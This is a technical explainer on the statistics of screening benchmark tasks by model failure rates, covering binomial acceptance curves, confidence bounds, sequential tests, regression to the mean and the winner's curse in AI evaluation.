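When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its pass rate p is 50%. One attempt provides p(1 − p) of statistical information about the model's ability, which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.16 at 20% or 80%, and about 0.05 at 5%. An attempt at a task with a 5% pass rate is therefore about a fifth as informative as one at a task with a 50% pass rate. If a model can never pass a task, further attempts add no information about its ability.

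Wang and colleagues had nine models attempt each question 40 times. They kept a question if at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of its attempts. That takes 360 attempts per question, while CentaurEval needs at most 40 per template.

They considered using the panel's average instead, but an average can hide extreme results. If eight models always pass a question and the ninth always fails, the average is 89%. That looks like a moderately easy question, but no model passes it only some of the time. One can conclude only that its difficulty lies somewhere between the ninth model's ability and that of the others. Someone who only wanted to rank the models could reasonably keep the question, because it separates the ninth model from the rest.

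### The rules side by side

The table below compares the eight rules. Where the designers mention no repeated attempts, it assumes one.

| Benchmark | Screening models | Attempts per model | Kept if | What is kept or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6, or 4 with images | 1 | All fail; in multiple choice, one may succeed | Question |
| ARCH-B | 4 | 1 | At most half succeed | Question |
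| HeurekaBench | 2 | 1 | At least one fails | Question |
| EuroExec | 1, plus a grader | 5 | Average checklist coverage is at most 60% | Question, after rewriting |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 2 | 1 per question | Both score below 70% | Family of questions, after rewriting |
| APEX-Accounting | 3 | 3 | Average score is among the ten lowest | Environment with 16 tasks |
| OckBench | A varied set | 1 | Average accuracy is 10–90%, then the most varied answer lengths | Question |
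| Dynamic Boundary Evaluation | 9 | 40 | At least one model passes 20–80% of attempts | Question |

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Four models each attempt five tasks once, and every task requires an exact answer. Model 1 is the strongest overall and Model 4 the weakest.

| Task | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0% |
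| B | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 25% |
| C | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50% |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 75% |
| E | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 100% |

Four of the rules give four different benchmarks:

- Humanity's Last Exam: every model must fail, so only A stays.
- ARCH-B: at most half may succeed, so A, B and C stay.
- HeurekaBench: a task goes only if all succeed, so A, B, C and D stay.
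- OckBench: the average must be between 10% and 90%, so B, C and D stay. (This is only the first step of its rule.)

The first and last of these benchmarks have no task in common. All four models score 0% on the first. Models 1 and 3 each solve two of the three tasks on the last, and Models 2 and 4 each solve one.

None of these rules depends on which models succeeded. For example, tasks B and C both pass the ARCH-B rule. Only the strongest model solves B, as one would expect of a hard task. On C, Model 1 fails while the weakest model passes. The cause could be chance, a faulty grader or a model-specific weakness, so a designer should check the attempts before keeping the task.

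### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Keeping only tasks that every screening model fails is the most direct way to leave headroom for future models. However, the designer then can't use the benchmark to compare the screening models, and has to work harder to rule out broken tasks. When few tasks would meet a strict limit, keeping the hardest part of the pool, as in APEX-Accounting, is a practical alternative.

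Tasks that some current models pass and others fail are better for telling those models apart. Setting both a lower and an upper limit on the average pass rate removes most of the uninformative tasks and takes little compute. The Dynamic Boundary Evaluation rule is more precise but needs many attempts. ARCH-B's limit of half is a compromise that removes the easiest questions but keeps those that every model failed.

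A designer can also serve both purposes by including some tasks from each group. The tasks with middling pass rates would rank today's models, and those that every model fails would become useful later. It would then make sense to report the two groups separately, because a large group of unsolved tasks lowers every model's score without helping to rank the models.

Training requires a different kind of selection, favouring tasks that the model solves only some of the time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, and the behaviour that led to success becomes more likely. There is nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails, and little left to learn if every attempt succeeds. With a true pass rate of 1%, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of including a success. With a pass rate of 30%, eight attempts have about a 94% chance of including both successes and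 failures.

According to Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), the company generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning for Beam, its first open-weight model. A screen that kept only tasks the model almost never passes would waste a lot of compute in a run of that size.

One possible rule for choosing training tasks is to keep those that a strong model passes clearly more often than a weak one. The strong model's successes show that the grader accepts at least some submissions, and the weak model's failures suggest that there is something to learn. In the invented example, comparing Model 1 with Model 4 would keep B and D. It would drop A and E, where the two models do equally well, and C, where the weak model does better. With one attempt per model, the gap could easily be luck, so a real screen would need several attempts. Even then, the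 screen could admit a task with a shortcut that only the strong model finds, and training on that task would teach the weaker model to use the shortcut.

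## What does "at most 1 pass in 20" prove about a template?

If a model solves at most 1 of 20 instances, a designer can be reasonably confident that the template's true pass rate for that model is below 22%. The result is much weaker evidence that the true rate is below 5%, even though 1 in 20 is 5%. With only 20 attempts, a template that the model solves 10% of the time often gives the same result as one it solves 2% of the time.

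This is the rule in CentaurEval's baseline test, but the same calculations work for any screen that counts passes and failures, with different numbers.

### The binomial model

Let p be a template's true pass rate for one model. The designer generates n instances independently, and the model attempts each once, passing with probability p.

A particular sequence of k passes and n − k failures has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The passes can fall in n! / (k! (n − k)!) different orders, so the chance of exactly k passes is

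P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

This is the binomial distribution. Under the 1-in-20 rule, a template qualifies with no passes or one, so the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = (1 − p)^20 + 20 × p × (1 − p)^19.

A template with a true pass rate of 10% has a 39% chance of meeting the limit of at most 1 pass in 20, even though its true rate is twice that limit. The chance of no passes is 0.9^20, or 12.2%, and the chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19, or 27.0%.

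### The operating characteristic curve

Factory inspectors have long had the same problem. They can't test every item in a large batch, so they test a sample of n items and accept the batch if at most c are defective. The operating characteristic curve of such a sampling plan plots the chance of accepting a batch against the true share of defective items. For a benchmark, the template is the batch, an instance is an item, and a pass by the model counts as a defect.

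The US standards institute NIST works through a plan that allows 3 defects in 52 items, in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*. It makes a useful comparison, because both plans accept about 74% of batches with a true rate of 5%:

| True pass rate | Accepted with at most 1 in 20 | Accepted with at most 3 in 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 98% |
| 5% | 74% | 74% |
| 10% | 39% | 22% |
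| 15% | 18% | 4% |
| 20% | 7% | 0.4% |

The larger sample gives a steeper curve, so the screen accepts more of the clearly hard templates and fewer of the clearly too easy ones. A perfect screen would accept every template whose true pass rate is at or below the limit and none above it, but that would take an unlimited number of attempts.

With 20 attempts, the rule often rejects good templates and accepts ones that are too easy. If the designer considers any true pass rate up to 5% acceptable, the rule wrongly rejects 26% of templates at exactly 5% and 6% of those at 2%. Quality inspectors call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The consumer's risk here is 39% for a template with a true pass rate of 10% and 7% for one at 20%.

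A template with a true pass rate of about 8% has a 50% chance of being accepted. The rule barely separates templates just below the 5% limit from those just above it. A template at 4% has an 81% chance of acceptance, and one at 6% has a 66% chance. The rule is reliable only for templates whose true rates are far apart. It accepts 95% of templates with a true rate of 1.8% and rejects 95% of those at 21.6%.

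These figures assume that each template is tested once. If a designer makes a cosmetic change to a rejected template and tests it again, an easy template is more likely to be accepted. At a true pass rate of 10%, the chance of acceptance rises from 39% with one test to 63% with two.

### Confidence bounds

The designer knows the result but not the true pass rate, so they need to infer the rate from the result. One way is to find the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For a 95% upper bound, this is the rate at which a result that low would occur only 5% of the time.

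After no passes in 20, the bound is the solution of (1 − p)^20 = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

After one pass, the equation is (1 − p)^20 + 20p(1 − p)^19 = 0.05. Solving it numerically gives p = 21.6%.

These are one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds, which statisticians call exact because they use the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Clopper-Pearson method guarantees its stated coverage but is conservative, so the intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

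If designers computed a 95% bound for many templates, the bound would be at or above the true pass rate at least 95% of the time. This is a property of the method, and it does not mean that a particular template with one pass has a 95% chance of having a true pass rate below 21.6%.

In CentaurEval, 42 templates had no passes in the baseline test and three had one pass. The upper bound on the true pass rate is 14% for each of the 42 and 22% for each of the other three. Most of the true rates are probably much lower than these bounds, but 20 attempts are too few to establish that for any single template.

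### The Bayesian reading

To say how likely it is that a template's true rate is below 5%, a designer needs a prior, which is a description of what they believed before the test. A uniform prior treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k passes in n attempts, the updated belief about the true rate is a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. For one pass in 20, this is Beta(2, 20), and

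P(p ≤ 5%) = 1 − 0.95^21 − 21 × 0.05 × 0.95^20 = 28%.

A template that only just qualifies is therefore more likely to be above 5% than below it. A template with no passes is in a better position:

| Result | Average of the updated belief | Chance that the true rate is at most 5% | Chance that it is at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 66% | 89% |
| 1 of 20 | 9.1% | 28% | 64% |

People designing a hard benchmark don't think a 90% pass rate is as likely as a 2% one. Suppose the designer starts with a belief equivalent to having already seen eight failures and no passes, so that they expect a rate of about 10%. After 1 pass in 20, the chance that the true rate is at most 5% is 43%, which is higher than 28% but still less than half.

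*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses uniform priors so that the error bars depend on the test results and not on what researchers expect of a model. A designer could also base the prior on the results of other templates, but would have to include the rejected ones, because the accepted templates were selected for their low observed rates.

### Why ordinary error bars fail

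The most common error bar for a pass rate is the Wald interval, which uses the normal approximation. It is the observed rate r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). The interval relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of the paper's title), which implies that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve.

A bell curve is a very poor approximation for twenty results that are nearly all failures. With no passes, r is 0, so the standard error is also 0 and the interval is the single point 0. The designer would have to conclude from 20 failures that the model can never solve the task. With one pass, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative pass rates.

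Bowyer and colleagues show both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. They also give a formula for when the interval extends below zero. With 20 attempts, this happens for 1, 2 or 3 passes, so the normal approximation gives a nonsensical interval for every result from 0 to 3.

They then simulated 80,000 sets of test results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulation drew true rates evenly from the whole range, and the approximation does worse when the true rate is low. For a template with a true rate of 5%, 20 attempts produce no passes 36% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. Across all possible results, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time.

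Three alternatives are about as easy to compute. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate at which the observed result would not be surprising, judged by the standard error at that rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval is similar but uses exact binomial probabilities. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the Beta distribution.

| Method | 95% interval after 0 of 20 | 95% interval after 1 of 20 |
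|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

(The upper ends are higher than the one-sided bounds of 13.9% and 21.6% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

The three sound methods nearly agree, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the first method. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because Clopper-Pearson intervals are too wide in practice. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound still has an advantage for a screen because it never understates the risk on average and corresponds directly to the operating characteristic curve.

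Newer work also supports using Wilson intervals. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports them because many of its observed rates are close to zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and recommends Wilson intervals for a single pass rate.

Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the average varies. In the simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere. When all 20 observed results are failures, every new sample also consists of 20 failures, so the basic bootstrap again gives an interval of zero width.

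Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A set of 20 instances meets that minimum, but the 10 instances per model in CentaurEval's cross-model test do not. The cut-off is a judgement about where methods in general become unreliable. The exact binomial bound is still valid with 10 attempts, but it is very wide.

### What stronger claims cost

Twenty attempts are too few to show with 95% confidence that a template's true pass rate is below 5%. A designer would need 59 attempts with no passes, or 93 with at most one. The first figure is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is at most 0.05.

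| Passes allowed | Attempts for a 10% bound | Attempts for a 5% bound | Attempts for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The production record of Terminal-Bench 3 works out to about $3.70 of agent spending per trial. At that price, 20 attempts at each of 45 templates would cost about $3,300, and 93 attempts at each would cost about $15,500. The real difference would be larger, because the designer also has to test the templates that fail.

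The designer has to fix the number of attempts and the permitted passes in advance. Suppose they plan 59 attempts with no passes, see one pass, and decide to continue to 93. A template can now qualify with either no passes in 59 attempts or one pass in 93. If its true pass rate is 5%, its chance of acceptance rises from 5% to about 7.5%, so the confidence falls from 95% to about 92.5%.

The plan that needs the fewest attempts for a given bound also rejects many good templates. With 59 attempts and no passes allowed, a template with a true pass rate of 2% qualifies only 30% of the time, and with 93 attempts and one pass allowed, only 44% of the time. A designer who wants a large benchmark could lose most of their hard templates.

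NIST describes the usual remedy, which is to choose two points on the curve and find a plan that fits both. For example, a designer might want to accept at least 95% of templates with a true rate of 2% and at most 5% of those with a true rate of 10%. The smallest plan that does this allows at most 4 passes in 89 attempts. The 1-in-20 rule accepts 94% of templates at 2%, which nearly meets the first requirement, but it also accepts 39% of those at 10%.

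Whether the extra attempts are worth it depends on what the designer wants to claim. If the aim is only to remove tasks that the model usually solves, 20 attempts are plenty, since a template with a true pass rate of 30% has less than a 1% chance of surviving the screen. If the designer states in the benchmark's description that models almost never solve the tasks, 20 attempts per template are too few to support that claim for each template.

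### Stopping at the second pass

A designer can save many attempts without changing any decision. Under the 1-in-20 rule, a template can't qualify once it has two passes, so there is no reason to continue. The average number of attempts then depends on how easy the template is:

| True pass rate | Average attempts when stopping at the second pass |
|---|---|
| 2% | 19.6 |
| 5% | 18.1 |
| 10% | 14.9 |
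| 20% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 |

Suppose 60 of 100 candidate templates have a true pass rate of 50% and the other 40 have a rate of 2%. Running all 20 attempts on each template takes 2,000 runs. Stopping work on a template at its second pass takes about 1,025 runs on average and keeps exactly the same templates. The designer can also skip the last attempt if the first 19 all fail, because a single pass would still be within the limit.

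The saving requires running the attempts in sequence or in small batches. Starting all 20 at once gives the result sooner but uses compute for every run.

Stopping a run early, at a pass, tends to inflate the observed pass rates of rejected templates. If a template's true pass rate is 50%, the observed rate at the second pass averages about 61%. Accepted templates do not have this problem if they all receive the full 20 attempts.

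A Bayesian analysis needs no correction for stopping early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that the updated belief depends only on the prior and the observed results, not on the rule that ended the test. However, the instances must be tested in random order. If a generator starts with small inputs and works up to large ones, the first few instances may be the easiest, and two early passes would then be weak evidence about how the model does on the rest.

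### Wald's sequential test

Stopping at the second pass can end a test early, but the designer still sets the maximum number of attempts in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in which the results determine how many attempts to run. The designer chooses two possible values of the true pass rate to distinguish between, and after each attempt updates a score that measures how much better one value explains the results than the other.

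In this example, the hard rate is 5%, the easy rate is 20%, and the designer wants at most a 5% chance of error at either. A pass is four times as likely at 20% as at 5%, so it adds ln(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.386 to the score. A failure is slightly more likely at 5%, so it adds ln(0.80 / 0.95) = −0.172. The designer rejects the template as too easy if the score reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944, and accepts it if the score falls to −2.944. Testing continues while the score is between those limits.

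The designer accepts the template after 18 failures in a row, after 26 failures if there has been one pass, or after 34 if there have been two. They reject it after three passes in the first 10 attempts or four in the first 19, with similar limits after that.

This test wrongly rejects about 3% of templates with a true pass rate of 5% and wrongly accepts between 4% and 5% of those with a true pass rate of 20%. It takes 31 attempts on average at the 5% rate and 23 at the 20% rate. A test with a fixed number of attempts needs 50 to keep both error rates at or below 5%, and it accepts templates with at most 5 passes.

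*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's method to a related problem, detecting when a change to an AI agent has lowered its pass rate. It cites the classical result that no other sequential test with the same error limits needs fewer attempts on average when the true pass rate is either of the two chosen rates. For the same reason, an industrial standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2006) recommends sequential plans where ordinary plans would require prohibitively large samples.

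Wald's test can take many attempts when a template's true pass rate lies between the two rates, because at about 11% the score moves neither up nor down on average. The test also has no maximum length, so a designer with a budget has to set one and decide what to do with templates that reach it. The 1-in-20 rule is simpler to explain and never takes more than 20 attempts, but it makes more errors.

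### Fresh instances and repeated attempts

The binomial model requires each attempt to have the same chance p of passing and the results to be independent. A template whose instances differ in difficulty can still meet both requirements, provided that the designer generates the instances independently and the model attempts each one once.

Suppose the model always solves 10% of a template's possible instances and never solves the rest. A randomly generated instance then has a 10% chance of being one the model solves, so the chance of a pass is 10% on every attempt, just as if all the instances were equally hard. More generally, if pass probabilities vary between instances, the chance of passing a randomly generated instance is the average of those probabilities, which is the template's true pass rate. The number of passes in 20 attempts, each on a newly generated instance, follows the binomial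 distribution exactly.

Repeated attempts at one instance are different, because its difficulty affects all of them. In the same example, there is a 90% chance that the designer picks an instance the model never solves. Twenty attempts at it would all fail, and the template would qualify. The chance of acceptance therefore depends heavily on how the designer spends the 20 attempts:

| Instances | Attempts at each | Chance of acceptance at a true rate of 10% |
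|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 4 | 59% |
| 1 | 20 | 90% |

This example is extreme because every instance is either trivial or impossible. Repeats do less harm when instances differ less in difficulty. But for a fixed number of attempts, repeats never provide more information about the template's true pass rate than fresh instances, which are easy to generate from a template.

Near-copies cause the same problem. If a designer chose a template's numbers once and generated 20 instances by changing only the names, the model would in effect face the same instance 20 times. The designer has to draw new numbers for each instance. Even then, the bound applies only to the range of instances the generator produces, and the template could be much easier with numbers outside that range.

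Something other than the task can also link results. If the service that runs the model fails for an hour, every attempt in that hour may fail. Industrial sampling plans also assume that results are independent. *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, from the British standards body BSI, advises inspectors to count an item only once if any of its defects could share a cause. Luo and colleagues similarly count up to 25 automatic retries as a single attempt.

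Repeats are still useful for studying individual questions. Wang and colleagues run each model 40 times on each question to measure that question's pass probability, which they need to place it on a scale of difficulty. Those attempts would give no direct information about other questions from the same pattern.

CentaurEval's published results suggest that its instances do differ in difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 3 of the 450 tasks in the finished benchmark on one attempt, or 0.67%. If every task had that same chance on every attempt, the share solved at least once in ten attempts would be

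1 − (1 − 0.0067)^10 = 6.5%,

or about 29 tasks. The headline figure is 3.11%, or 14 tasks. (The breakdowns by difficulty and by job imply 16, which is still far below 29.) The natural explanation is that the model has a fair chance on a few tasks and almost none on the others, so further attempts often solve the same tasks again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit this too: it solved 1 task on one attempt and 3 on ten, where equal difficulty would predict about 10.

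The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the calculation for Claude uses only three passes. If all the tasks were equally hard, with a pass rate of 0.32% per attempt, ten attempts at each task would solve about 14 tasks, as observed. One attempt at each would solve three or more about one time in six. Results for each task would resolve the question by showing whether the same few tasks account for most of the passes.

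A model that solves no tasks on one attempt may still be able to solve some of them. GPT-4.1 solved none of the 450 tasks on one attempt, but it solved 6 of them at least once in ten attempts.

Differences in difficulty also matter when a designer combines results from several templates. Luo and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.23% to 1.94% for Claude's overall rate of 3 in 450. This matches the Wilson formula, which avoids the faults of the normal approximation. But the formula treats the 450 tasks as independent, although they come from 45 templates with 10 tasks each. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. Methods that ignored the groups gave unreliable intervals, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for them had the right coverage at every sample size. The published interval for CentaurEval's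 overall rate is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

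## How does selecting tasks by their failures distort the scores?

When a designer keeps templates because a model failed them, the screening results make those templates look harder for that model than they are. Some templates survive because they are hard, and others because the model had bad luck on the instances it was given. The bad luck doesn't carry over to new instances, so the model's pass rate rises on them even though neither the model nor the templates have changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

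### One hundred candidates

Suppose a designer has 100 candidate templates, and the model's true pass rate is 2% on half of them and 15% on the rest. Under the 1-in-20 rule, a template with a 2% pass rate has a 94% chance of acceptance by the binomial formula, and one with a 15% pass rate has a 17.6% chance. The rule therefore accepts about 47 of the harder templates and 9 of the easier ones.

The model passed about 20 of 1,120 screening attempts on the 56 surviving tasks, or 1.8%. Its true average pass rate on these tasks is about 4%, so it would pass about 45 times if the designer ran 20 new instances of each.

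Most of the gap comes from the nine easy templates, which have a pass rate of 3.9% in the screen but a true rate of 15%. The hard templates also look slightly harder than they are, at 1.4% instead of 2%, because about three of the original 50 had two or more passes by chance, and the designer removed them along with their passes.

The rejected templates' scores are distorted in the other direction. Their observed pass rate is about 17%, but their true average is about 14%, because some of them had lucky passes. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a similar pattern between successive versions of a model. Accuracy rose on most questions where the old version had scored low and fell on most where it had scored high. Regression to the mean explains only part of this, since different model families got worse in different subjects.

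The size of the distortion depends on the mix of hard and easy templates in the pool. If only 10 of the 100 candidates are hard and 90 are easy, about 25 survive the screen, and 16 of those are easy. The survivors' average observed pass rate is 3%, but their true average is 10%. The screen rejects any template with an observed rate above 5%, so the observed average will be low even if the pool was poor, and it isn't evidence that the screen worked.

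### Retesting and revision

A designer who retests rejected templates makes this worse. A template with a true pass rate of 15% has a 17.6% chance of acceptance on each test, so its chance of acceptance within five independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.176)^5 = 62%.

Requiring a template to meet the limit twice has the opposite effect. The table shows each procedure applied to the original pool of 50 hard and 50 easy templates. The observed rate comes from the tests that the templates passed.

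| Procedure | Templates kept | Easy ones among them | Observed pass rate | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 56 | 9 | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Up to five tests, one success is enough | 81 | 31 | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| Two tests, both must succeed | 46 | 2 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The true averages differ by more than four percentage points, but the observed rates differ by less than one, so someone who saw only the successful tests could hardly tell the procedures apart.

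Most designers need to revise their templates, and doing so is legitimate when they have a reason for the change. For example, a designer might read the model's attempts, see that a visible test revealed a rule the model was supposed to find in the documents, and remove that test. The revised template has its own true pass rate, so the old results no longer apply and it needs a full set of new instances.

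Changing only a company's name and rerunning the screen amounts to screening the same task again. Many changes fall between this and a real increase in difficulty, and the results are a poor guide to whether a change worked. Suppose a template had 3 passes in 20 attempts before a change and 1 in 20 after it. If the change did nothing and the four passes fell at random among the 40 attempts, at least three would land in the first 20 about 30% of the time. With 1 pass after the change, there would have to be at least 6 before it for the corresponding chance to be below 5%.

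EuroExec's question writers needed about 30 attempts per question. Many of their rewrites probably did make the questions harder, but with so many attempts, some questions could have passed the screen by chance. Writing down what a change should do before testing it, and setting a maximum number of attempts, helps reduce this risk.

### What pooling gains

Each template gets only 20 baseline attempts, but 45 templates together provide 900. If all the templates have the same true pass rate, the designer can estimate it much more precisely from all 900 attempts.

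In CentaurEval's baseline test, 42 accepted templates had no passes and three had one. The simple estimate is 3 in 900, or 0.33%. This is slightly too low, because the screen would have removed any template with two or more passes. The ratio of templates with one pass to templates with none avoids the problem, since the screen keeps both. For a common true rate p, the expected ratio is

P(1) / P(0) = 20p / (1 − p).

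Setting this equal to 3/42 gives p = 0.36%. The 95% upper bound, calculated the same way, is about 1%. The bound for a single template with no passes was 14%.

The correction is small here because a model with a true pass rate of 0.36% almost never passes more than once in 20 attempts. It would matter more if many templates were at the limit of one pass. If 22 templates had no passes and 23 had one, the simple estimate would be 2.6% and the corrected estimate 5.0%.

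Luo and colleagues later measured a higher pass rate, 0.67%, for the same model on the finished benchmark. The increase could be chance, although it looks like regression to the mean. If the true rate were 0.36%, a result at least that high would occur about one time in five, even on new instances.

This all assumes that the model has the same true pass rate on every template, which the data can't establish. Suppose the model could never solve 41 of the templates, perhaps because some were broken, and had a 10% true pass rate on the other four. On average, 2.8 of the 45 accepted templates would have one pass, which is about what the designers saw. The true average would be 0.9% instead of 0.4%, and no template would have a rate near either number.

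### Partial pooling

If true rates vary, the designer can use partial pooling, which estimates each template's rate from its own results and from how rates vary across the whole pool. It pulls an estimate more strongly towards the pool's typical rate when the template has few attempts or an unusual result.

In the example of 100 candidates, a template with no passes has about a 5% chance of being one of the easy ones. Its expected true rate is therefore 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 15%, or about 2.7%. A template with one pass has a 33% chance of being easy and an expected rate of 6.3%. The table compares these estimates with the alternatives:

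| Passes in 20 | Each template alone | One common rate for all | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.8% | 6.3% |

Even with its correction, the common-rate method gives 2.8% for a bank whose true average is 4%. Partial pooling gets the average right and also identifies the templates that most need rechecking. The 1-in-20 results were enough here because the example specifies the two rates and how common they are. A real designer has to estimate how rates vary, which requires the results of rejected templates.

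*Knowing When to Stop* recommends partial pooling particularly when some items have many more attempts than others, as usually happens in a screen that stops testing a template at its second pass.

Partial pooling is also useful when successes are rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models. Too few people completed each task for separate analyses to reveal much. With partial pooling across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an upper bound of 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

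### The winner's curse

The top model on a leaderboard is usually there partly because it is good and partly because the tasks happened to suit it, so its score tends to be too high. This is known as the winner's curse. A screen selects tasks with the lowest pass rates instead of models with the highest scores, so those pass rates tend to be too low.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the top model's sample score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess to estimate what it would be with the full number of tasks.

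The estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and was largest on two benchmarks with 50 tasks each. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%, and correcting for the overstatement lowered their scores by 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

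Xu and colleagues checked the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. Each time, they chose the top model on one half and scored it on the other. Its score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. This bias comes from having a limited sample of tasks, so keeping the tasks private would not remove it. They calculate that halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

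Their correction is a form of bootstrap, so it would be of little use for a screen like CentaurEval's. For a template with 20 failures in 20 attempts, it would estimate the distortion as zero. New instances are the only direct way to measure the distortion.

The same bias appears when people try many prompts and report the best one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested this with eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using two prompt-search methods with four budgets each. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions used to pick it, the results were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Part of this gap arises because the reference averages over several good prompts instead of taking only the best. But in their simulations the overstatement also grew with the number of candidates,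 as it would for a designer who retests a template many times.

Their remedy is to split the questions repeatedly, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and then average the results. This uses the available questions efficiently when new ones are expensive. For a designer with a template generator, it is easier to generate more instances.

### When the selection set is reused

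*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies many rounds of selection on the same data. In its experiments, a language model rewrites its own instructions, tests four new versions on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that were not used for selection.

Their main study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. They fixed the design and hypotheses in writing before starting. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

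A loop can therefore appear to improve when it has not. In a smaller experiment, a model started from instructions that were already good. With 16 selection questions, it appeared to gain 12.5 points on one task, but its held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points. On another task, it appeared to gain 14.1 points, but its held-out accuracy did not change.

The size of the effect follows from how much the candidates really differ. Let s² be the variance of their true performance and e² the variance of the separate random errors in their scores. If both are roughly bell-shaped, the expected true advantage of the best candidate over the average candidate is its measured advantage multiplied by

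s² / (s² + e²).

When the candidates are nearly equal or the test is small, most of the measured advantage is luck. In experiments with 16 questions, Hu and Tang found that the true advantage was between 1% and 51% of the measured one.

They also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, such as picking a candidate on half the questions and confirming it on the other half, but none reliably improved the final held-out results. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used did remove the average bias in the reported gain. It also reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, though a sample that small is still noisy.

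Similarly, a designer who keeps rewording a template and running it on the same 20 instances may end up with wording that happens to make the model fail on those instances but is much less effective on others.

### Scores close to zero

*Humanity's Last Exam* reran its screening models on the finished set of surviving questions. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%.

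Phan and colleagues explain that the scores are low partly because of the design, and above zero because models answer inconsistently. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing it in a single-attempt screen, and may then get it right the next time. The screen also allowed one model to answer each multiple-choice question correctly, so some of a model's correct answers may be to questions it had already answered correctly in the screen.

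The designers kept these questions instead of filtering more aggressively. They warn that the true lower limit of the models' ability on the set is unknown, and that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Guessing alone makes small changes in low scores hard to interpret. A model that guessed blindly on the multiple-choice questions, which are about 24% of the set, and failed everything else could score up to 0.24 × 20%, or 4.8%. Three of the four screening models scored less than that. A rise from 3% to 4% could mean that a model knows more, or only that it is more willing to guess or better at ruling out implausible options.

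### Screening on one set and reporting on another

The practical rule is to screen on one set of instances, report on another, and publish how many candidates were tried.

In the example of 100 candidates, the designer would discard the screening results of the 56 survivors and generate 10 new instances of each. The resulting 560 attempts would give an unbiased estimate of the true average, 4%, usually to within about 1.6 percentage points. At the $3.70 per trial calculated earlier for Terminal-Bench 3, they would cost about $2,100.

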